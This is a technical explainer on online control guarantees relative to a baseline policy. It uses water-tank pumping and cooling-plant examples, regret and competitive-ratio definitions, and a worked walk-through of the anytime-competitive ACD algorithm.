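# Guarantees against a baseline policy in online control: what it means never to do worse than a trusted heuristic

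## Baseline policies, costs and benchmarks in online control

Online control is the problem of operating a system over time without knowing its future inputs. A controller repeatedly observes the system, acts and is penalized according to the result, and each action changes the conditions for the next. Researchers work on the problem in control theory, online algorithms (procedures that must answer each request before seeing the next) and reinforcement learning (programs that improve their decisions by trial and feedback). In many systems a trusted rule already does the job passably. Engineers would like to replace it with a policy learned from data, but first they want assurance that the new policy will never do much worse than the old rule on whatever the rule protects. Researchers disagree about what "never" and "much worse" should mean here, and about whether the old rule is the right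 comparison at all.

### A tank on a roof

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) study buildings 75 metres high with 80 cubic metres of rooftop water storage in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*. Pumps lift water from the mains into the tank, and the building's occupants draw it down. Each hour, the controller decides how much to pump. The tank's level is measured, but the coming demand is unknown. The level should stay near 40 cubic metres, partly because the tank also feeds the fire-protection system. Lifting one cubic metre takes 0.272 kilowatt-hours, and the price and carbon intensity of electricity change through the day, so the timing of pumping affects both cost and emissions.

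The level at the start of hour h is the *state*, xₕ. The amount pumped is the *action*, uₕ. Demand, wₕ, is an input that the controller can neither choose nor see until the hour is over. Together they fix the next state:

xₕ₊₁ = xₕ + uₕ − wₕ

Each decision is a *round*, and H consecutive rounds make an *episode*. Here a round is an hour and an episode is a day, so H = 24. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from what the controller has observed so far.

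Cost and reward then accumulate over the episode. A guarantee bounds the *cost*, and the learner tries to raise the *reward*. For the tank, the cost of an hour is mainly the squared distance of the level from 40, and the reward is the saving in money and carbon. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for heavy pump load to the squared distance and call the sum "safety risk". In other problems, cost and reward are the same quantity, as when a utility asks only that its new electricity bill not exceed the old one.

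### Why operators have baselines and want to replace them

Most pumps and chillers already run on rules. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one supplied with Anytown, a model town in the water-network simulator EPANET. A pump opens when the level in its tank falls below 5.0 and closes when the level rises above 8.0. An engineer can check this rule on paper, and it needs no forecast. But it responds only to the tank level, so the pump may run even when electricity is most expensive.

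Large cooling plants use a more elaborate heuristic called the Sequence of Operations, a set of rules that switches equipment on and off and sets targets for each machine, such as a water temperature. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that these rules are rarely efficient because there are a huge number of possible target combinations, the best one depends on weather and occupancy, and the equipment changes as its surfaces foul and its sensors drift. Scheduling in data centres has the same problem. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scheduler designed to keep delays short, when postponing flexible jobs to hours of cleaner electricity would cut emissions.

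A trusted rule of this kind is a *baseline policy*, written π†. It can be the practice of human operators rather than a program. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), for instance, draws on three years of minute-by-minute records of what operators did at one facility. A baseline can serve several goals at once. Pump operators must also avoid frequent switching, which wears out the equipment, and keep the stored water fresh. These policies tend to waste electricity. Pumping can account for up to 80% of the energy a municipal water system uses, and *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) names errors in demand forecasts as one of the main obstacles to scheduling it better.

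Luo and colleagues used learned policies to cut the energy use of two commercial cooling plants by about 9% and 13% in live trials, compared with rules that engineers had tuned beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, puts early savings in data-centre cooling costs in the low double digits against manually configured baselines, but adds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms.

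A learned policy can reduce energy costs but increase operational risk. In the roof-tank experiments, the purely learned policy had an average energy cost of 6,169 dollars, against 7,344 for a cautious baseline, and emitted about 10% less carbon. But its worst-case risk ratio was 6.17, compared with 2.04 for the baseline. With heavy noise added to the demand data, the learned policy's ratio rose to 11.0 and the baseline's to 4.09. The trade-off was milder in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), where the learned controller delivered more cooling per unit of electricity than the rule (8.81 against 8.03) but ran chillers below their minimum load more often, for short spells when demand was very low.

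The rule is not always the safe choice. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, a controller built on an industry guideline wasted cooling on idle groups of servers, and temperature violations followed. However, a learner that could not control the individual valves held temperatures less well than the rule did. In Anytown, Salaorni and colleagues' learned controller reduced the risk of overflow compared with the default rule. Operators still tend to keep the rule available as a fallback. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned system in Luo and colleagues' trials returned control to the Sequence of Operations whenever it had no safe action left.

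### Ratios, differences and benchmarks

Judging how well a policy has done requires a benchmark and a way of comparing the policy with it. An invented day on the tank shows how much the result depends on these choices. Demand is a steady 6 cubic metres an hour, the pumps can deliver at most 8, and the day begins with the level at 34. Each hour, the baseline pumps the difference between 40 and the current level. It therefore pumps 6, the residents use 6, and the next hour starts at 34 again. If the cost counts only the squared distance from 40, it is 36 for each hour and 864 for the day.

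Someone who knew the demand in advance would have run the pumps at full capacity for three hours, raising the level to 36, 38 and then 40, and then matched demand. The total cost for that day would have been 36 + 16 + 4 = 56. This is the *offline optimum*, the lowest cost attainable when all the inputs are known beforehand. A policy's *competitive ratio* is the largest ratio of its cost to the offline optimum over all possible inputs. The baseline's ratio on this day is about 15, so its competitive ratio is at least that.

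A less demanding benchmark is the best fixed policy from some family, chosen in hindsight. For example, the baseline, with its target of 40, belongs to the family of policies that fill towards a target level. The best target for this day is 46, which costs 56, the same as the offline optimum. The two benchmarks are equal only because demand was steady. If residents used 3 cubic metres an hour at night and 9 in the evening, no single target would suit every hour, and the offline optimum would cost less than the best fixed target.

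Comparisons with a best fixed policy usually use *regret*, which is the benchmark's total reward minus the learner's or, for costs, the learner's total cost minus the benchmark's. On the invented day, the baseline's regret is 864 − 56 = 808. Theorists look for "sublinear" regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control*, explain the trade-off between regret and competitive ratio. Sublinear regret is the tighter guarantee, because the learner's average cost catches up with the benchmark's, whereas even the best possible competitive ratio allows the learner to remain a constant factor worse indefinitely. But the competitive ratio uses a stronger benchmark, the offline optimum. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020)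 reports that the best fixed linear policy can cost an order of magnitude more than this optimum, so a learner with sublinear regret against that policy may still perform badly.

*Dynamic regret* is the difference between the controller's cost and that of the offline optimum. *Competitive Control* (2021) treats it as a close relative of the competitive ratio. Dynamic regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the controller does, even when the disturbances are merely random. This is a good reason for the usual practice of using differences with a weaker benchmark and ratios with the offline optimum.

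Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, study a problem in which a learner picks a point each round and incurs a cost for the point plus a penalty for moving. They prove that no algorithm, randomised or not, can achieve both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio, even if the point is a single number and the costs are linear. For linear systems with quadratic costs, however, Goel and colleagues show that one algorithm achieves both sublinear regret and the best possible competitive ratio, up to an additive term that grows more slowly than the horizon.

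The third benchmark is a given baseline policy. It is usually the weakest of the three, consistent with the figure of 864, but it is a specific policy, and the operator knows from experience how it performs. Guarantees against a baseline commonly allow the learner's cumulative cost to exceed the baseline's by a fraction λ, the *multiplicative slack*. Some also allow a fixed extra amount b in each round, the *additive slack*, which matters when the baseline's cost is so close to zero that a fraction of it allows almost no excess.

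### The virtual state

In a problem without a state, comparing with a baseline only requires calculating the cost the baseline would have incurred on the same input and subtracting. The comparison is harder in control because past actions still affect the current state.

Suppose a learned policy takes over on the hypothetical day and skips the first hour of pumping because electricity is expensive. From then on, it does exactly what the baseline rule prescribes for the current level.

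| Hour | Level under the baseline | Level under the learner | Baseline's cost | Learner's cost | Ratio of running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 34 | 28 | 36 | 144 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 100 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 34 | 32 | 36 | 64 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 2.11 |

Over the first four hours both policies pump 24 cubic metres, so the learner uses no less energy. Its gain is the price difference on the roughly 1.6 kilowatt-hours it moves out of the expensive hour. The skip adds no cost in the hour it happens, but it adds 200 units over the next three hours. Once the gauge reads 28, no action can bring the cost of hour 2 below 144, so a controller with a limit has to check it before skipping.

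No gauge shows the baseline's level from hour 2 onwards, because it is a *virtual state*, the state the system would be in had the baseline acted from the start. In *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, Xu (2026) uses the term "counterfactual trajectory" for the whole sequence of states and actions a policy would have produced under the demand that actually occurred. Steering a system from one policy's trajectory onto another's has a recovery cost. In Xu's analysis, a controller's regret is at most the regret of choosing which trajectory to follow plus a multiple of the recovery costs.

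Evaluating the baseline at the tank's actual level hides the damage from the skip, because the baseline's cost then includes that damage too. At 28 its cost would be 144, the same as the learner's, and the two tie in every hour. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes this flaw in the standard definition of regret when the environment reacts to the learner. The definition keeps the learner's history and swaps in the comparator's action one round at a time, a situation that could never occur. An algorithm can keep its regret small by finding an action that makes every choice in the following round as bad as possible and repeating it, since all its competitors then look equally bad.

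Their correction, *policy regret*, evaluates the comparator on the history that its own actions would have produced. This standard is much harder to meet. If every later loss can depend on the first action, no learner that sees only its own losses can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The guarantee becomes possible if an action's effect disappears after a fixed number of rounds. The tank on the invented day meets this condition because the skip has no effect after hour 4. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to games, evaluating the comparator against the responses that its own actions would have provoked.

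For the tank, simulation can give the baseline's cost. At the end of each hour the controller has the tank's starting and ending levels and the amount it pumped, so it can calculate demand by subtraction and feed that demand to a simulated copy of the tank under the baseline. This requires that demand not depend on the pumping, and it fails if the real tank runs dry, because the meter then records only the water delivered rather than the full demand.

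When a cooling system has unknown, random dynamics, there may be no copy of the system on which to run the baseline. Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper on anytime-competitive learning addresses this case. The learner sees only the states its own actions lead to, so it must use bounds on how far the baseline's states could have drifted from them.

Luo and colleagues used a third method in their live trials. For three months they alternated daily between the learned policy and the Sequence of Operations, discarded two hours of data after each handover, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. This gives a credible average comparison, but it can't determine what cost the Sequence of Operations would have incurred on a particular afternoon when the learned policy was in control.

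### Four views of the guarantee

Suppose an operator allows the learner 25% more cost than the baseline. Skipping the hour adds 23% over the whole invented day, which is within the allowance, but at the end of hour 3 the running total is 159% over the baseline's. Researchers who require a bound at every round of every possible episode, called *anytime competitiveness*, would forbid the skip. Others accept a bound that holds with high probability while the policy is still learning, and let the learner use the margin it gained by beating the baseline earlier. A third group uses recorded data to estimate whether the new policy beats the baseline, and deploys it only if the evidence is strong enough. A fourth group argues that guarantees should instead compare the learner with the best decisions in hindsight, since a learner can stay within 25% of the baseline's cost of 864 on a day when 56 was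 possible.

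## The case for a bound that holds in every round of every episode

Yang and colleagues gave the strictest of the four views its definition in their 2023 paper on anytime-competitive learning. A learned policy π is (λ, b)-anytime competitive with the baseline π† if

Jₕ(π, y) ≤ (1 + λ) Jₕ(π†, y) + hb, for every round h and every possible sequence y.

Jₕ is the cumulative cost of the first h rounds, and λ and b are nonnegative. For each round, the sequence y contains the function that turns the current state and action into the next state, and the cost and reward functions. The transition function is random, and the learner doesn't know its distribution. Among the policies that satisfy the inequality, the learner seeks the one with the highest expected total reward. This expectation averages the reward over random outcomes, but the cost constraint involves no such averaging.

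"Every round" means that a policy may not exceed the bound in the morning and make up for it in the evening. "Every possible sequence" includes even the rarest heatwave. Each episode is one such sequence, so the bound also applies to the first training episode, when the learner starts with no data.

### Judging both policies on the same draw

The same y appears on both sides of the bound, so if Tuesday is hot, the bound compares the learner's cost on that Tuesday with the cost the baseline would have incurred that day in its own virtual state.

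Comparing the learner and the baseline on the same random draw makes the requirement achievable. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered requiring a learner's actual rewards to keep up with the baseline's at all times, but rejected this as impossible. Even the optimal policy can have an unlucky run, and allowing for that would require slack that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The difficulty is worst when the two policies face independent random events. Suppose a chiller trips on one day in ten whatever the controller does. Under a learner that copies the baseline exactly, the chiller will still trip on some days when it would not in an independent run of the baseline. On a shared draw, the chiller trips on the same days under both policies and their costs are equal, so at least one policy, the baseline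 itself, always satisfies the bound.

A shared draw has to specify what would have happened under the action the controller didn't take. Transition probabilities don't determine this. For example, two actions may each trip the chiller one day in ten, either on the same days or on different ones. Yang and colleagues specify it by drawing a whole function, which gives an outcome for every state and action. This is natural for weather or water demand, because the input is the same whatever the controller does. For a fault that depends on the action, it is a modelling choice that is hard to check, since the operator sees the outcome of only one action.

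### Why an average is not enough

An unreliable cooling policy can overheat a data hall and bring down its services, and a low average temperature over the rest of the month does not undo the outage. Yang and colleagues argue that operators of such systems need a limit on the cost in each episode, whereas most constrained reinforcement learning limits only the expected cost. They add that the danger is greatest early in training, when the learner is still exploring.

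McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection with the example of a car, which cannot run on fuel it has only in expectation or will get later. They require the cumulative cost to stay within a fixed budget, instead of a limit set by a baseline, at every moment with probability one. Refuelling counts as a negative cost. If no cost were negative, checking every round would add nothing, because a running total that ends within a fixed budget would never have exceeded it. Against a baseline, the check matters even when all costs are positive, because the limit rises during the episode and a learner can overspend before it has risen.

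Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that a controller can meet a cost bound on average and still break it often in individual tests. They simulated a data centre that postpones flexible jobs, using 2019 records of demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud and of renewable generation in California. The cost grows roughly with the square of the work left waiting, and the baseline schedules as much capacity as it can. One learner, required to respect the relaxed bound only in expectation, did so but broke the anytime bound in 27.5% of tests with λ = 2 and in 58.6% with λ = 6. The rate was probably higher with λ = 6 because the larger λ also loosened the learner's expected-cost limit, and the learner used the extra room. A learner with no cost constraint had a worst-case cost of about 5,016, against 35 for the baseline. Controllers with the enforcement algorithm never broke the bound, as the theorem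 predicts, even when an untrained network proposed the actions.

Some guarantees are of intermediate strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes constraints that a controller merely tries to satisfy, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that always hold. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the learner's expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode. This rules out the common practice of running the baseline in early episodes to build up a margin for later exploration, but the expectation still averages over the good and bad outcomes an episode could have.

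Earlier work also sought to satisfy constraints with certainty, but without a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) limits the units of damage in a run with probability one, and shows that the policy must keep count of the damage so far. *Sauté RL*, by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), builds the safety constraint into the state so that any standard learning algorithm can work on the problem. Yang and colleagues say this method performs well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee of satisfying the constraint.

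### What the bound allows

Suppose an episode has three rounds, and the operator sets λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The baseline's costs are 4, 0 and 2, Learner A's are 7, 0 and 0, and Learner B's are 1, 1 and 7.

| Round | Baseline's running total | Ceiling | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.3 | 7 | 9 |

A fails in the first round, although its total of 7 is well below the final ceiling. B's last round costs 3.5 times the baseline's, but B still passes.

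B's success is a problem for the argument about the data hall. If these costs measure overheating, B kept the hall cool for two hours and then let it get much hotter than the baseline would have. Unused allowance carries forward, so the bound does not limit each round separately. A learner with no cost in the first two rounds could incur 9.3 in the third. An operator who fears one bad hour needs a separate limit for each round, or at least a cost that rises so steeply with temperature that one bad hour would use up the allowance.

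Gan and Mandal (2026) address this weakness in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They limit the expected remaining cost after every history that the policy could reach, partly because low early costs can otherwise offset high later ones. Their limits depend on the current state and not on a baseline, but the same idea can be applied to the example. Applying the same slack to the baseline's remaining costs gives limits of 9.3, 3.2 and 3.1 at the start of the three rounds. A's remaining costs are 7, 0 and 0, so it passes. B's are 9, 8 and 7, so it fails from the second round on. Each learner passes one of the two rules and fails the other, and an operator might reasonably want both rules. Gan and Mandal's limit is still on an expectation, so a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster.

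The additive slack is easy to underestimate because b applies per round. It reaches Hb by the end of the episode, and a learner that has saved it may use it all at once. On the invented day at the roof tank, the baseline's cost was 36 in every hour, so b = 9 alone and λ = 0.25 alone give the same ceiling all day, with 216 units of slack by the end. They differ on a day when the baseline holds the level at exactly 40 and has zero cost, because a learner with only multiplicative slack could not let the level move at all. In the three-round example, the baseline's zero in round 2 is less restrictive because 2 units of multiplicative slack remain from round 1. If its costs had come in the order 0, 4, 2, the first ceiling would have been 0.1.

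The meaning of λ also depends on where zero lies on the cost scale, because adding a positive constant to every round's cost loosens the guarantee. If every round has a minimum cost of ε, subtracting it from both policies' costs leaves a constraint with the same λ but an additive slack of b + λε. In the data-centre experiment, the cost is at least 1 per round even when no work is waiting, so with λ = 2 and b = 2 the learner could incur three times the baseline's cost of delay plus 4 units per round.

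The guarantee literally means "never worse than the baseline" only when λ = b = 0. In the experiment, λ = 2 allows at least three times the baseline's cost, and λ = 6 allows at least seven times. Yang and colleagues leave out this slack in their closing summary and describe the learner's cost as never exceeding the baseline's. Setting both terms to zero would make that description true, but it would also rule out any plan that costs slightly more than the baseline at first and much less later.

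### What the operator has to know beforehand

Without prior knowledge of the system, a learner can be certain of meeting the bound only by following the baseline. If nothing restricts the possible cost functions, then the first time the learner departs from the baseline, one of those functions gives the new action a cost above the ceiling, whatever the values of λ and b. The bound must hold for every possible sequence, so the learner can't take that action. Experience doesn't remove the problem when the dynamics are random, because a thousand uneventful trials can show that a bad outcome is unlikely but can't rule it out.

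Yang and colleagues accept this and assume that the learner knows certain properties of the system. The main ones are the *Lipschitz constants* of the costs and the transitions. If a function has a Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. The learner must also know the minimum cost, and how far apart two runs of the baseline can end up when they start from different states.

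For the roof tank, these constants follow from arithmetic. Pumping one extra cubic metre raises the level by one cubic metre. The squared distance from 40 has a slope of twice the distance, and since the tank holds 80 cubic metres, the distance is at most 40 and the slope at most 80. When the learner skipped 6 cubic metres in the earlier example, a constant of 80 would have limited the added cost in the next hour to 480, while the true increase was 108. Such an overestimate restricts the learner more than necessary, but the guarantee still holds, which it would not with an underestimate.

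Defenders of the strict bound reply that engineers can often supply such constants. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue this for a related task, tuning a controller by trying settings on the real machine without ever choosing a dangerous one. Popular methods need a bound on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, an abstract measure of its complexity. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. A Lipschitz constant can come from physics or a detailed simulation, but practitioners must judge it case by case. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also treats the Lipschitz assumption as the more intuitive one.

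Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used the approach to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. To check a new setting, their algorithm takes the safety margin measured at a setting it has already tried and subtracts the largest possible measurement error, then the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two settings. If the result is not negative, the new setting is safe. The car improved its tracking without leaving the test track or breaking another constraint. The run shows that the method is practical, but it is weak evidence that the constants were right, because a run with constants that were too small could have gone equally well by luck.

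Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, says instead that the Lipschitz constant is rarely known. It is a maximum over the whole input space, so measurements at some points can give only a lower bound on it, because the function may be steeper between them. Keslin can construct a lower confidence bound and adjust it so that it is more likely to overestimate the constant, but it is still not certain to do so. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds that the bound on measurement noise is also unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the abstract norm it was meant to replace.

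The defenders' reply seems right for systems like the tank, where conservation of water fixes the transition and the walls limit the cost. It is weaker where the constants are estimated from data or from a simulator sampled at a limited number of points. The bound is then only as certain as the estimate, so in practice the operator has a high-probability guarantee, which is what the second view openly offers. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) states a similar limit, although it uses "anytime" to describe constraints that hold at every iteration of training. With random dynamics and a finite number of episodes, it states, those constraints can hold only in probability.

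### The difficulty of finding the best policy

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint can be very hard, even when the system is fully known. McMahan and Zhu prove that their fixed-budget problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each round offers one item. Taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, and the budget is the bag's capacity. The problem is hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. If the constraint is on expected cost instead, linear programming finds the best policy efficiently.

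The policy must also track its cumulative cost. In the three-round example, a last-round cost of 7 was acceptable only because B's earlier costs totaled 2. Without this record, a policy must either be too cautious or risk a violation, and McMahan and Zhu show that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large. Small changes in the budget can also matter a great deal, as in a knapsack problem, where a slightly smaller bag may not fit the most valuable item.

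*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later resolved part of the difficulty by giving an efficient algorithm for a single anytime constraint that comes as close to the best reward as the user wishes. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm can exist for two or more constraints, or for a single limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. Requiring the policy to stay within budget only with high probability therefore does not make the computation easier.

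Under Gan and Mandal's constraint on future costs, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy may use only the current state. They give an efficient algorithm for policies that may use the whole history, as long as the operator tolerates small violations of the constraint. Their example of why history helps is a process that starts at one of two equally likely points and then reaches a common junction, where the only profitable action costs 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at the first starting point and 1 at the second. A policy that uses only the current state must always decline the action, but one that uses the history can take it whenever the process started at the second point, which happens half the time.

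Comparison with a baseline removes one of these obstacles. With two fixed budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. With bounds relative to a baseline, the baseline itself is always such a policy, because on a shared draw it satisfies any number of these bounds. Finding the best policy remains hard, because McMahan and Zhu's fixed budget is a special case. If the baseline incurs its whole cost in the first round and both slack terms are zero, the ceiling is constant. Yang and colleagues search only among policies that meet a simpler condition, stricter than the bound, that the learner can check from what it observes.

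## Keeping the bound when the system's dynamics are unknown

In place of the full bound, Yang and colleagues use a condition that limits how far the learner's action can be from the action the baseline would choose in the same state. Their 2023 algorithm, Anytime-Competitive Decision-making (ACD), calculates this limit at the start of each round. The learned policy then proposes an action, which ACD carries out if it is within the limit. Otherwise ACD projects the action, replacing it with the nearest one within the limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the proposals.

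The limit is hard to calculate because the learner can neither observe nor simulate the baseline's virtual state. An action also affects later costs through random transitions that haven't happened yet. ACD handles both problems with worst-case estimates of how far the effects of a deviation can spread.

### What the operator has to supply

ACD needs no forecasts and no probabilities. It needs five facts about the system and the baseline, and they must hold for every possible draw of the random inputs:

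- Changing the state or the action by one unit changes that round's cost by at most L_c.
- Changing the state or the action by one unit changes the next state by at most L_f.
- Changing the state by one unit changes the baseline's action by at most L_π†.
- No round costs less than ε, which can be zero.
- If the baseline runs from two different states on the same random draw, the gap between the runs after k rounds is at most p(k) times the initial gap.

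Yang and colleagues call the last of these the *telescoping property*, and p the *perturbation function*, with p(0) = 1. Suppose first that the roof tank's pumps have unlimited capacity. From any level below 40, the baseline fills the tank to 40 before the hour's demand is subtracted. Two runs that start at different levels therefore reach the same level an hour later, and p(1) = 0. If instead the pumps deliver at most 8 cubic metres an hour and the residents may draw 8, both runs can pump at full capacity all day without closing the gap between them. The operator then has to set p(k) = 1 for every k, even though the gap closed within a few hours on the invented day.

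In *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems*, Lin, Preiss and colleagues (2022) use an exponential version of this property, which they call contractive perturbation, under which the gap after k rounds is at most Cρᵏ times the initial gap, where ρ is less than 1. They relate it to contraction theory, the study of systems whose trajectories converge. They require it only for states within a bounded region, because it is often hard to verify outside linear systems. Yang and colleagues' assumption is more demanding because it has no such restriction.

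### How a deviation spreads

The deviation in round h, written dₕ, is the distance between the learner's action uₕ and π†(xₕ), the action the baseline would choose at the learner's actual state. ACD takes only the baseline's action from the actual state and accounts separately for the damage from deviating. This avoids the mistake described earlier, in which comparing costs at the tank's real level hid the damage from skipping an hour of pumping.

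By the start of round 3, the learner has chosen two actions in the real run, and the baseline has chosen two in the virtual run. To compare the resulting states, we use an intermediate run in which the learner acts in round 1 and the baseline acts in round 2. This run matches the real one until the action in round 2, so their states differ by at most L_f d₂ at the start of round 3. The intermediate and virtual runs already differ in round 1, so their states are at most L_f d₁ apart at the start of round 2. Both then follow the baseline for one round, after which they are at most p(1) L_f d₁ apart. The gap between the real and virtual states is therefore at most L_f d₂ + p(1) L_f d₁.

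The same argument works for any round, with one intermediate run for each past action that separates the real run from the virtual one:

‖xₕ − xₕ†‖ ≤ L_f [p(0) dₕ₋₁ + p(1) dₕ₋₂ + … + p(h − 2) d₁]

All the runs share one random draw, so comparing them doesn't require knowing how likely that draw was. ACD can therefore work with an unknown distribution of random inputs, provided that the constants hold.

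A gap between the states leads to a gap between the costs. The state affects the cost directly, and it also affects which action the baseline takes, so one unit of state gap changes the cost by at most L_c(1 + L_π†). The learner's deviation in the current round adds up to L_c dₕ. Yang and colleagues collect these effects in a weight q(j, i), the most that one unit of deviation in round j can change the cost of round i:

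q(j, j) = L_c

q(j, i) = L_c (1 + L_π†) L_f p(i − 1 − j), for i > j

Adding the weights gives Γ(j, n) = q(j, n) + q(j, n+1) + … + q(j, H), the largest possible effect of one unit of deviation in round j on the total cost from round n to the end of the episode. Counting from round j itself, this is Γ(j, j). If p shrinks exponentially, Γ(j, j) stays below a fixed value however long the episode is. If p stays at 1, Γ(j, j) grows in proportion to the number of rounds left, and the learner has very little freedom to deviate early in a long episode.

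### Estimating the baseline's unseen cost

After each round the learner observes its own cost, cᵢ. The weights limit how much the baseline's cost could have differed from it, so the baseline must have incurred at least

ĉᵢ† = max{ε, cᵢ − [q(1, i) d₁ + … + q(i, i) dᵢ]}.

If the learner has copied the baseline from the start, every deviation is zero and the estimate is exact. The more it has deviated, the lower the estimate falls, until it reaches the minimum cost ε.

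ACD uses the lowest possible value because the ceiling depends on the baseline's cost, and overestimating that cost would make the ceiling too high. As a result, ĉᵢ† never exceeds the learner's own cost. A learner that has beaten the baseline gets no credit for it, because its observations are also consistent with the baseline having done better. Lower costs even reduce its future freedom slightly, since the multiplicative slack is a fraction of the baseline's estimated cost, which is then smaller.

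### Updating the allowed deviation

Before any costs arrive, the learner can count on only a small amount of slack. The baseline costs at least ε in each round, so the gap between its running total and the ceiling grows by at least λε + b per round. ACD therefore starts with an allowance of D₁ = λε + b and requires, in every round,

Γ(h, h) dₕ ≤ Dₕ.

Yang and colleagues call Dₕ the "allowed deviation", but it is measured in units of cost. The largest permitted deviation is Dₕ divided by Γ(h, h). ACD counts the full cost of a deviation in the round in which it occurs, including the part that will only be incurred later. That part is a *reservation*, slack held back because leaving the baseline's trajectory also affects later costs.

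From round 2 on, ACD calculates the allowance as

Dₕ = λε + b + max{Dₕ₋₁ − Γ(h−1, h−1) dₕ₋₁, Rₕ₋₁}

where Rₕ₋₁ is the sum of (1 + λ) ĉᵢ† − cᵢ − Γ(i, h) dᵢ over all past rounds i.

The expression before the comma is the unused part of the previous allowance. R is recalculated from the observed costs. It equals the guaranteed part of the ceiling minus the costs already incurred and the reservations for past deviations. R is usually the larger of the two when observed costs are well above ε, because λ then applies to a known cost instead of the minimum.

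The proof is by induction. Suppose that, at the start of round h − 1, the bound is guaranteed in all remaining rounds if, at every later point, the deviations made since then have used a total allowance of at most Dₕ₋₁ plus λε + b for each additional round. After round h − 1, subtracting the allowance used by its deviation gives a sufficient condition for the rounds that remain. The observed costs give another, with R in place of the unused allowance. Either condition guarantees the bound by itself, so ACD can use the more generous one. The induction starts at round 1, where the cost weights alone show that an allowance of λε + b is safe.

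The learner also always has a permitted action. It cannot use more than its allowance, so the unused part is never negative and the next allowance is at least λε + b. A deviation of zero is therefore always within the limit. However bad the earlier proposals were, the learner can return to the baseline's action in the current state and continue from there, and the bound will hold.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) defines a safe action set as the actions after which some policy can still satisfy the constraints in all later rounds. ACD uses a smaller set, centred on the baseline's action. For a single pump, this set is an interval around the amount the baseline would deliver.

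### A three-round example

Let H = 3, L_c = L_f = 1, L_π† = 0.5 and p(k) = 0.5ᵏ. The minimum cost is ε = 1, and the operator allows λ = 0.2 and b = 0.1. One unit of deviation in round 1 can change the costs of rounds 1, 2 and 3 by up to 1, 1.5 and 0.75, for a total of up to 3.25. One unit in round 2 can change the total cost by up to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and one unit in round 3 can change it by up to 1.

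| Round | Price Γ(h, h) | Allowance Dₕ | Largest deviation | Deviation used | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.3 | 0.092 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.712 | – | – |

The first allowance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.3, which permits a deviation of 0.3 / 3.25 = 0.092. The learner copies the baseline and observes a cost of 4. The baseline's cost must also have been 4, so R₁ = 1.2 × 4 − 4 = 0.8. This exceeds the unused 0.3, so D₂ = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the observed cost had been 1, R₁ would have been 0.2, and ACD would have carried over the unused 0.3, giving D₂ = 0.6.

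In round 2 the learner deviates by the full 0.44. This could raise the cost of round 2 by 0.44, and ACD reserves another 0.66 for round 3. The observed cost is again 4, but the baseline's cost could have been as low as 3.56, so round 2 contributes 1.2 × 3.56 − 4 − 0.66 = −0.388 to R₂. Round 1 still contributes 0.8, which makes R₂ = 0.412. The learner has no unused allowance, and D₃ = 0.712.

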